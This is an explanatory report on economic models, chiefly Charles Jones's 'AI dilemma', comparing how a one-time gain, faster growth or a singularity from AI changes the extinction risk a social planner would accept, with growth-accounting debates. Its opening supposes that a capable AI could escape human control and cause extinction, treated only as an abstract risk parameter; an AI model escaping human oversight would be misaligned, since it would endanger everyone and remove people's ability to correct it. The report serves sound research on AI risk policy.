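# One-time gain, faster growth or singularity: how the modelled benefit of AI changes the extinction risk worth accepting

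## The decision being modelled

Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect living standards in very different ways. Wynne and Derr charted several of them for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870. One line on the chart continues that trend to 2050, and another adds a modest boost from AI. A third shows a world in which machines can produce everything, and a fourth shows one in which machines have caused human extinction.

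An AI capable enough to transform the economy may also be capable enough to escape human control. Economists have therefore begun to ask how large a chance of extinction the benefits would justify. Their answers depend partly on the form they expect the benefits to take. AI might raise consumption once, permanently raise the growth rate of consumption, or make growth accelerate so fast that consumption becomes infinite at a finite date. Comparing these possibilities requires using the same decision rule and the same set of numbers for each.

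### Adopt or decline

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled this decision in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and later writers have built on his formulation. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, followed in 2024. Jones first models a society that chooses how long to run a risky AI, where longer use brings both more consumption and more danger. He then considers a starker, permanent choice between adopting AI and declining it. If society declines, consumption keeps growing at its ordinary rate. If society adopts, everyone dies at once with probability δ. With probability 1 − δ, everyone survives, the danger is over, and people enjoy whatever AI brings.

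A social planner makes the choice. This is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by maximising total expected welfare. Let W₀ stand for welfare without AI, and W_AI for welfare with AI if humanity survives. Extinction counts as zero, so the expected welfare from adopting is

δ × 0 + (1 − δ) × W_AI.

Adopting is at least as good as declining when (1 − δ) × W_AI is no smaller than W₀. Solving for δ gives the highest risk the planner would accept, the risk cutoff:

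δ* = 1 − W₀ / W_AI.

Only the ratio of the two welfare totals matters. The size of today's population multiplies both and drops out.

One advantage of this rule is that readers can calculate the cutoff without estimating how dangerous AI is, then compare it with any estimate they find credible. Such estimates vary widely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question.

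The rule also assumes a planner who, as Jones points out, is indifferent between the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse. One reason, given by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in *The Economics of p(doom)*, is that reproduction can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. A planner who considered extinction worse would accept less risk than the formula allows.

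### Utility and the value of being alive

To calculate W, the planner needs a way to turn consumption into wellbeing. Jones uses CRRA utility (the letters stand for constant relative risk aversion), a standard formula in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) when γ is not 1,

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, and the curvature, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. An additional dollar adds c^(−γ) to utility. If a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much under log utility (γ = 1), a quarter as much when γ = 2, and an eighth as much when γ = 3.

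Economists usually use γ to describe how people spread their spending over time. In this model it also determines how willing humanity is to risk extinction, and it is not obvious that one number can describe both. Growiec and Prettner, who use the same family of functions, call this "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

In most economic problems, the constant ū does not affect the choice. A household comparing two spending plans receives ū under either plan, so it cancels. It does not cancel when one of the options is death, because a person receives ū only while alive.

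The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so Jones can assign zero to death. Any life worth living must then have a utility above zero. Without ū, the formula fails this condition whenever γ is above 1. For example, if γ = 2 and consumption is measured in units of today's average, so that c = 1, the formula without ū gives a year of ordinary American life a utility of −1. A planner who relied on it would prefer extinction. Adding a large enough ū makes the utility positive.

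When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility. The other term in the formula is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so utility approaches ū. Even unlimited consumption can therefore add only a limited amount of utility.

To put a number on ū, Jones starts from the value of a year of life:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The numerator is the wellbeing a person gets from being alive for a year. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more unit of consumption, converts that wellbeing into money. Dividing by c then expresses that amount in years of consumption. If utility were equal to consumption, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth what the person consumed in it. With curved utility, v is typically higher because u(c) includes the first units of consumption, which pay for things like food and shelter and matter far more than the last ones.

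Jones sets v at 6 for the United States today, based on a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000 per person. With c = 1, the marginal utility u′(c) equals 1 whatever the curvature, so v is simply today's utility:

v = ū + 1 / (1 − γ).

At γ = 2 this becomes 6 = ū − 1, so ū = 7. The same step gives ū = 6.5 at γ = 3 and ū = 6 with log utility. At today's average consumption, all three curves give a life a utility of 6 and an extra unit of consumption a utility of 1. They differ in the utility they give to consumption far above today's level, which is where the benefits of AI would lie.

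Growiec and Prettner fix the constant by setting utility to zero at the consumption needed for bare subsistence, rather than starting from an observed value of life.

### Discounting and the baseline

Welfare, W, is the sum of everyone's utility over all future years, with later years counting for less. Three rates determine how much less. The planner discounts the future at a rate ρ. Births, at rate b, add people whose utility counts, and ordinary deaths, at rate m, remove them. Together they make up the effective discount rate:

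r = ρ − b + m.

Jones sets ρ − b to 1% and m to 1% (a life expectancy of 100 years), so r is 2%. At that rate, a year of wellbeing 35 years from now counts for about half as much as one today, and an endless future at constant utility is worth 50 times a single year. The sum includes people not yet born, so the planner counts extinction as the loss of every later generation as well as the present one.

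A steady risk of extinction from sources other than AI would act much like a higher discount rate. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of Jones's work, Houlden (2024) explains that with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, a unit of welfare next year is worth 0.99 units now.

The baseline calibration is therefore v = 6, r = 2%, ordinary growth of 2% a year, today's consumption equal to 1, and a single exposure to extinction risk when AI is adopted. Other choices are defensible. For example, Growiec and Prettner assume ordinary growth of 1.75% and try discount rates from 0.2% to 5%.

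These numbers are enough to calculate welfare without AI. Consumption t years from now is e^(0.02t). At γ = 2, utility in that year is 7 − e^(−0.02t), and discounting multiplies it by e^(−0.02t). Summing over all future years gives

W₀ = 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

The 350 would be the value of having utility at its ceiling for ever. The 25 is the shortfall from that ceiling, which shrinks each year as consumption grows.

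With log utility there is no ceiling, and utility in year t is 6 + 0.02t. The sum is

W₀ = 6 / 0.02 + 0.02 / 0.02² = 300 + 50 = 350.

That 350 matches the first term of the previous sum only by coincidence. This report calculates both totals from Jones's set-up, counting today's population as 1. Jones's own calculations approximate log utility with γ = 1.01. The totals are measured in years of today's average consumption, valued at what a little more consumption is worth to people now. If consumption never grew again, the total would be 6 / 0.02 = 300 under either utility function, so ordinary growth adds 25 to the value of the future at γ = 2 and 50 under log utility.

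### Three shapes of benefit

W_AI depends on the path that consumption follows after a successful adoption. Without AI, the path is c(t) = e^(0.02t).

A **level jump** multiplies consumption once and leaves its growth rate alone:

c(t) = (1 + j) × e^(0.02t),

where j is the proportional gain. A temporary burst of faster growth has nearly the same effect in the long run. In the modest scenario that Wynne and Derr describe, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. Once the decade is over, growth returns to its old rate, and what remains is a level about 3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

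A **growth acceleration** changes the rate itself, permanently:

c(t) = e^(g × t), with g above 2%.

Jones uses a growth rate of g = 10%. Forecasters sometimes combine a one-time gain with faster growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists a scenario from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI adds 18% to productivity over ten years and one percentage point to the growth rate. Together, the two gains nearly double output over 20 years.

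A **singularity** takes consumption to infinity at a finite date T. A simple path with this property is

c(t) = 1 / (1 − t/T)^k for t before T,

where k is a positive number that sets how steep the climb is. The growth rate on this path is k / (T − t), which itself becomes infinite as the date approaches. A rising growth rate is not sufficient on its own. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, distinguish this hyperbolic growth from double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate climbs exponentially. Double-exponential growth soon produces enormous numbers, but it never reaches infinity. Jones considers the most extreme singularity, with T = 0, so that consumption is infinite from the day of adoption.

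The table shows consumption as a multiple of today's in three separate cases: an immediate jump of 18%, growth of 10%, and a singularity 50 years away with k = 1. The multiples were calculated for this report.

| Years from now | No AI | Level jump | Growth acceleration | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12 | 2.0 |
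| 50 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 148 | infinite |

On these numbers, people are richer with 10% growth than on the path to a singularity until the final year. A planner who discounts the future may therefore value a distant singularity less than its end point might suggest.

### What the model leaves out

Jones's planner has only two options and takes δ as given. In reality, society could spend money to lower the risk, or wait until it falls. Jones acknowledges both omissions, but suggests that at some point it may be impossible to reduce the risk any further, and that calculations of this kind would then apply to whatever risk is left.

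His 2025 paper models how much to spend on reducing extinction risk. More spending lowers the risk, but some of it remains however much is spent. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output each year for a decade, even if future generations are given no weight.

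The case for waiting is less clear-cut, because delay also does harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to treating life without AI as a safe baseline, given that about 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and asks how long they should wait while safety research lowers the risk. The longest delays make sense when safety progress is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. Houlden adds a six-month pause to Jones's first model and assumes that it cuts the yearly risk from AI by 5% or 10%. The pause raised welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares earlier and later pauses for safety research, and finds that a later pause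 is better only when stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have faded.

Perhaps the largest simplification is that a single planner decides for society. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that works through the equations, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". In practice, several companies are competing to develop advanced AI. In the two-player race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, a planner demands a larger prize before deploying than either player would, because the planner counts both players' losses from ruin.

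*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when competing firms would stop. It quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, two firms advance a technology whose progress may trigger a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though no earlier than a monopolist would. If firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. Both firms may then never stop, which makes disaster certain even though both would have preferred to stop together.

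## The view that AI raises living standards once

The level jump is the most modest of the three benefits. Firms adopt AI over some years, and growth then returns to its old rate. The best-known estimate of such a gain comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks and asks how much cheaper AI will make them over ten years. To turn the answer into a figure for the whole economy, he uses Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting:

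TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that the affected tasks make up × average saving in their cost.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. If a group of tasks makes up 10% of GDP and its cost falls by 20%, TFP rises by about 2% (10% × 20%). AI would also cause workers and machines to move between tasks, but when the changes are small this adds almost nothing to TFP, because firms in a competitive economy have already put workers and machines where they are most valuable.

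To estimate the share of affected tasks, Acemoglu starts from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 classify about 19,000 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do. He counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of it. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20% of the US economy. Automating many of them would cost more than it saved, so Acemoglu includes only the share that firms could profitably automate. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that this share would be 23% for exposed computer-vision tasks within ten years, and Acemoglu applies that figure to every kind of exposed task. The affected share is 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%.

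The cost saving comes from two experiments. In one, people with access to ChatGPT completed short writing tasks 40% faster. In the other, customer-service staff with an AI assistant worked about 14% faster. The average is 27%. This is a saving in labour costs only, and labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying the two results gives

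0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or a TFP gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

Acemoglu considers even this an upper bound. Both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognise. Other exposed tasks, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, have no clear measure of success. He assumes that these harder tasks make up about a quarter of exposed tasks and that AI saves about a quarter as much on them, which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53%.

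Higher productivity also encourages investment, so GDP rises by roughly 0.9% to 1.2%, which is more than the rise in TFP. A stronger investment response could raise GDP by about 1.5%, but the additional investment would not make people better off because they would fund it by consuming less.

The gain in consumption is therefore about 1%, equal to six months of ordinary growth. A society that declined this AI would reach every future living standard about half a year later than one that adopted it.

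Acemoglu has barely changed the estimate since. In a June 2026 interview (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*), he put the TFP gain at about 0.55% and the share of tasks that firms will profitably automate at about 5%.

### Disputes over the size of the gain

Many economists who expect larger gains from AI use the same formula with different inputs. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, puts the exposed share at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure. Both estimates start from data by Eloundou and colleagues, who gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%. Acemoglu took the score to mean 50% and excluded those tasks, whereas Arnon includes them.

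Aghion and Bunel, two economists who published their own estimate in 2024, are more optimistic about every input. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their assumptions with Acemoglu's:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
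| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The tenfold difference comes from several smaller disagreements multiplied together. Acemoglu's inputs also rest on early evidence, such as the writing experiment, which used ChatGPT-3.5. More capable systems could raise both the number of tasks worth automating and the saving on each.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's economic impact but leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research. Acemoglu does leave out AI's effect on science, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. That judgement looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Even Moll and Imas (2026), who argue against forecasts of very fast growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion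 in AI capabilities is already happening.

However, faster research may speed up growth only temporarily. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a model in which new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. If research effort rises once and stays at its new level, discovery speeds up for a time and then slows to its old pace, leaving a larger stock of ideas. In their most extreme scenario, AI raises research input by about a third by 2030. Holding it there would eventually make the stock of ideas 10% larger, but the gain by 2030 is only 0.6%. They regard these effects as a lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

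### Why a boom ends as a level jump

Recent history gives some support to the idea of a one-time gain. US productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and has had only one brief burst since, when output per hour rose by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. The economist Diane Coyle notes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to annual US growth in the late 1990s. Five years of such a boost would make an economy permanently about 5% larger.

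Arnon projects a similar pattern for AI. Its contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then shrinks as firms run out of profitable new uses. GDP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Growth stays slightly higher, by just under 0.04 percentage points a year, so the gain is not entirely one-time. The industries that use AI most tend to grow faster, and they come to make up more of the economy.

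A technology can keep improving but stop adding much to growth. Coyle points out that an hour of good reading light took about three hours of labour to buy in the mid-19th century and less than half a second by the late 20th. Yet electricity generation now makes up only about 2% of the British economy. Hulten's theorem implies that making it another 10% cheaper would raise productivity by just 0.2%. If AI makes some kinds of work very cheap, they may also shrink as a share of spending, and further improvements to them would then raise productivity less.

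The work that AI cannot do also limits the gain. Acemoglu assumes that tasks complement one another, so that plenty of one is a poor substitute for another. With his elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making a share s of the economy's tasks free multiplies output by 1 / (1 − s)², if total labour and capital stay the same. Making Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks free would raise output by about 10%. Making all the exposed tasks free, which account for 20% of the economy, would raise it by about 56%. This report calculated both figures. They are much larger than Acemoglu's forecast, but each is still a one-time gain.

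In the same expression, the limit on output disappears as s approaches 100%, so the case for a level jump depends on people continuing to do a substantial share of the work. Acemoglu accepts this. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all human tasks, and that he doubts such AI is near.

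Economic data do not yet show how large the gain from AI will be. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth have been small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Such small effects could mean that the eventual gain will be modest or that a large one has barely begun.

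### The risk that a level jump justifies

Suppose successful adoption immediately multiplies consumption by λ, and growth then continues at 2%. The cutoffs below are this report's own calculations, using Jones's formula and the baseline calibration.

At γ = 2, welfare without AI is 350 − 25 = 325, where 25 is the total shortfall from the ceiling on utility. Multiplying consumption by λ divides the shortfall by λ, so the gain is

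25 − 25/λ = 25(1 − 1/λ).

The cutoff is this gain divided by welfare with AI:

δ* = 25(1 − 1/λ) / (350 − 25/λ).

Doubling consumption removes half the shortfall, which adds 12.5. Dividing that by 337.5 gives a cutoff of 3.7%. A tenfold rise removes nine-tenths of the shortfall and gives a cutoff of 6.5%. Going from double to ten times today's consumption therefore raises the acceptable risk by less than the initial doubling does.

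With log utility, multiplying consumption by λ adds log λ to utility in every future year. At a discount rate of 2%, a permanent addition is worth 50 times its yearly amount, so

δ* = 50 log λ / (350 + 50 log λ).

Every doubling now adds the same amount, 34.7. One doubling justifies a risk of 9%, and a tenfold rise justifies 25%.

The next table applies these formulas to the round numbers and to several projections. It treats each projected gain in GDP as an immediate and equal gain in consumption. This overstates the benefit, because most of the gains would take years and some would go into investment.

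| Size of the jump | Source of the figure | Cutoff at γ = 2 | Cutoff with log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Roughly Acemoglu | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| 3.7% | Arnon, for 2075 | 0.27% | 0.52% |
| 8.3% | Korinek and colleagues, "substantial" scenario for 2030 | 0.59% | 1.1% |
| 32% | Korinek and colleagues, "extreme" scenario for 2030 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Doubling | Illustration | 3.7% | 9% |
| Tenfold | Illustration | 6.5% | 25% |

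The 32% row is based on the assumption that growth falls back to 2% after the gain. Korinek and colleagues don't predict this; in their extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year in 2030.

For a small jump, the cutoff follows almost directly from the value of a year of life. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 1% rise in consumption is worth 1/600 of a year of life, every year. Without background growth, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 600 under either utility function. Growth lowers this cutoff to about 1 in 700 with log utility and 1 in 1,300 at γ = 2, because people in the future will be richer and so have more to lose and less need of the extra consumption.

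A risk of 1 in 1,300 is far below the 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave as their median estimates in the survey Jones cites. But those researchers presumably had in mind systems much more dangerous than the kind Acemoglu describes, which only makes some office work cheaper. Their estimates therefore should not be compared with the cutoff for a 1% gain, and the gap is not a reason for society to reject that kind of AI. Jones similarly argues that the AI most likely to transform living standards also seems the most likely to threaten human survival.

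If AI raised GDP but lowered welfare, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would be zero. Acemoglu gives a speculative example in which AI appears to raise GDP by 2% but reduces welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption, because some of the new activity is harmful or defensive, such as manipulative advertising and protection against cyberattacks.

### A gain that takes time

When the jump comes from a few years of fast growth, people wait longer for the full benefit. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% for ten years and growth then returns to 2%. From the end of that decade on, consumption is 2.2 times what it would have been without AI.

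At γ = 2, the shortfall from the ceiling comes to 5.82 during the boom and 7.53 in all the years after it, a total of 13.35 instead of 25. The gain is therefore 11.65, and

δ* = 11.65 / 336.65 = 3.5%.

With log utility, the gain is 36.3 and the cutoff is 9.4%. If the same 2.2-fold increase came on the first day, the cutoffs would be 4.1% and 10.3%. Spreading the increase over a decade lowers the acceptable risk only slightly, because most of the benefit comes after the boom ends.

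A boom on the scale of broadband justifies much less risk. One additional percentage point of growth for five years gives a cutoff of 0.3% at γ = 2 and 0.7% with log utility.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels first, by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. They note that becoming twice as rich by then requires growth of 4.7% a year, and they consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. If growth then fell back to 2%, the cutoff would be 1.9% at γ = 2 and 4.6% with log utility. If the faster growth continued, the benefit would be a growth acceleration rather than a one-time gain. These two cases justify different amounts of risk, but a 15-year forecast cannot distinguish between them.

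### Jones's first model

The best-known result in Jones's paper also concerns a one-time rise in living standards, even though in the model AI raises growth to 10% a year. The planner chooses how many years, T, to use AI. Each year of use multiplies consumption by e^0.1 and adds to the risk of extinction. But Jones simplifies the timing so that all the growth and risk arrive immediately, and survivors then consume the same higher amount forever.

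Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. With growth of g and an extinction risk of δ for each year of use, the planner stops when

v(c) = g / δ.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the planner continues until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. With log utility, that takes 40 years of use, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. At γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster with consumption, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If each year of use carries a 2% risk instead, g / δ is 5, which is below today's value of six, so the planner never starts, even with log utility.

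A one-in-three risk is the best choice for this planner when more use of AI raises both consumption and danger, but the planner would accept a higher risk rather than go without AI. With log utility, a 55-fold gain in consumption raises yearly utility from 6 to 10. After allowing for the one-in-three risk, expected utility is about 6.7, still clearly above the 6 without AI. If the only options were a 55-fold gain or no gain, the planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10 = 40%. If the choice were instead between no AI and using it for much longer than 40 years, the planner would prefer AI for up to roughly 95 years of use, when the total risk reaches about 61%.

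Jones's first model assumes no growth without AI, which makes forgoing AI less attractive than it is under the baseline calibration. If ordinary growth of 2% continues with or without AI, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for a 55-fold jump in living standards is 36% under log utility.

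## The view that AI raises the growth rate for good

If machines could do nearly all the work that people do now, AI could permanently raise the growth rate, not just provide a one-time gain. World growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek see no reason to insist that this cannot happen again.

### When machines can build machines

In today's economy, production requires both machines and workers. A factory that doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers does not double its output. Investment can keep adding machines but not workers, so labour eventually limits production. Long-run growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, by about 2% a year.

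Trammell and Korinek describe what changes if machines can replace workers completely. Output is then

Y = A × K + B × L,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. In this economy A has a simple meaning: it is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

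s × A − d.

Output soon grows at nearly the same rate, and the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

As an illustration, suppose that $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year and that 5% of the machines wear out. If people save 20% of output, they add $8 of machines and lose $5, so the economy grows by 3% a year. If they save 37.5%, it grows by 10%, and if they save half, by 15%. Nobody has to invent anything for this growth to continue. In an ordinary economy, by contrast, higher saving produces only a level jump, because the additional machines run short of workers. (If A also rises over time, growth keeps accelerating, which is the subject of the next section.)

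Machines can sustain growth without being perfect substitutes for people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output however much there is of the other. Growiec and Prettner explain that capital can sustain growth by itself once the elasticity between machines and labour is far enough above 1, and that the exact threshold depends on the rest of the economy.

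Consumption, which is what the planner cares about, can grow more slowly than the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build other machines without help but consumer goods still require workers. In one special case, consumption grows at α times the rate of the capital stock, where α is capital's share of income in the consumer sector. If α is one-third, the capital stock must grow by 30% a year for consumption to grow by 10%. If workers are harder to replace than this case assumes, consumption grows only as fast as labour productivity.

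Automating research without automating production has a smaller permanent effect. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. On that estimate, automated research would raise long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Growth could be much faster for a time while companies move computing power into research.

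Full automation could arrive even without a breakthrough in robotics. If a machine that can do any job costs a fixed amount and wages keep rising, the machine will eventually be cheaper than a worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, even if current data show no sign of it. The argument requires only that such machines be possible at some price, and it doesn't establish when this would happen.

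### How scarce land limits growth

Machines cannot replace everything. Production also uses land and natural resources, which do not multiply. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land, to the fully automated economy:

Y = A × K^α × (land)^(1−α).

Here A stands for the productivity of the whole economy, K for machines together with the workers they can replace, and 1 − α for land's share of income. In the long run, K grows at the same rate as output. Land does not grow at all. The growth rate of output, g_Y, therefore consists of productivity growth, g_A, plus α times itself:

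g_Y = g_A + α × g_Y, so g_Y = g_A / (1 − α).

Dividing by 1 − α accounts for a feedback. Higher productivity raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output again. This feedback is stronger when the factor that cannot multiply has a smaller share.

Today labour is the main factor that does not increase as output grows. Capital's share (α) is about 33%, so each percentage point of productivity growth supports 1 / 0.67 = 1.5 points of output growth. If machines replaced workers and land's share were 5%, α would be 95%, and each point would support 1 / 0.05 = 20 points. Trammell and Korinek describe the increase as more than an order of magnitude. Productivity growth of about 1.3%, which supports 2% output growth today, would then support about 27%.

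That number is very sensitive to land's share. The same formula gives growth of about 13% if the share is 10%, and less than 7% if it is 20%. It also assumes that the share stays constant while the economy becomes thousands of times larger. If machines were a poor substitute for land or energy, the share would rise towards 100% and growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income, their share is not noticeably rising, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth. But a low share today is weak evidence about an economy of that size, since an input can be cheap simply because nobody has yet needed much more of it.

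Land is also why growth settles at a constant rate in this model. Without land, steady technological progress would make growth accelerate indefinitely. A growth acceleration in the strict sense therefore describes an economy where machines can replace workers but not land.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar range with a different argument. They argue that once machines can do all the essential work, growth comes mainly from accumulating computing power and robots. Unlike the number of human brains, the number of computers per person can keep rising. Output growth could therefore rise towards the growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year based on the historical pace of Moore's law. This estimate is for general-purpose computing power. The computing power used to train leading AI models has recently grown much faster.

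They assume that energy and hardware will not limit economic growth. They acknowledge that electricity supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could do so, but expect that enough investment would overcome some of these constraints. Breakthroughs in fusion power or quantum computing could raise growth above 30%.

Other models of advanced AI also produce much faster growth. Korinek and Suh, whose work appears in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, find that full automation within 20 years would raise growth roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year, while wages fell by about 85%. Simulations by the research organisation RAND for 2025 to 2045 suggest a smaller effect. In them, an economy with AI agents that can copy themselves grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one where AI remains a set of specialised tools.

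### Weak links

Moore's law can also support the opposite conclusion. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year for six decades, yet US output per person has kept growing at about 2%. Charles Jones discusses this contrast in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). An economist's desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s and can invert a matrix almost instantly. Economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which matrix to invert.

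Jones calls such tasks weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. Its rubber O-ring seals became brittle in the cold, and the shuttle was lost in 1986 regardless of the quality of its other parts.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into a model of the US economy. Like Acemoglu, they assume that tasks complement one another, but they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3 instead of 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

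(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of GDP. Making software infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if σ were 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 18%.

These gains are probably understated, because the assumption that "nothing else changed" leaves out the work that displaced people could do elsewhere. If every cognitive worker moved to the remaining human tasks and was equally productive there, the labour available for those tasks would double. GDP would then rise by about 48%, by this report's calculation. This is still a one-time increase in the level of GDP, and a modest one for an economy with unlimited free cognitive labour.

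Growth can still speed up if automation keeps spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from this process. In the tasks that machines perform, machine productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Moving a task from people to machines therefore brings a small gain at first, which grows over time. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

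The historical estimates rely on ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far each had been automated in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation proceeded at half the estimated pace, the minimum productivity gap between machines and people across private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

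For the future, they simulate an economy in which automation helps to produce new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern for private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040.

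Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. In the slower simulation, if people must always perform 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls well below today's rate, to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at their work. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth climbs extremely slowly towards 19%. If machines take over every task, growth becomes explosive. The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so even decades of data might not be enough to tell whether AI had raised the growth rate for good.

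These numbers come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and have already changed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post by Bayesian Investor, discusses a version in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because automation could happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

A second criticism is that, in the model, each new idea makes machines better at all tasks in the same proportion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that innovators would concentrate on the bottlenecks. There is good economic reason to expect this. As automated work becomes cheap, spending shifts towards the remaining tasks, which increases the reward for automating them. Concentrating on bottlenecks would not help, however, with tasks that people want a human to do, such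 as playing professional sport.

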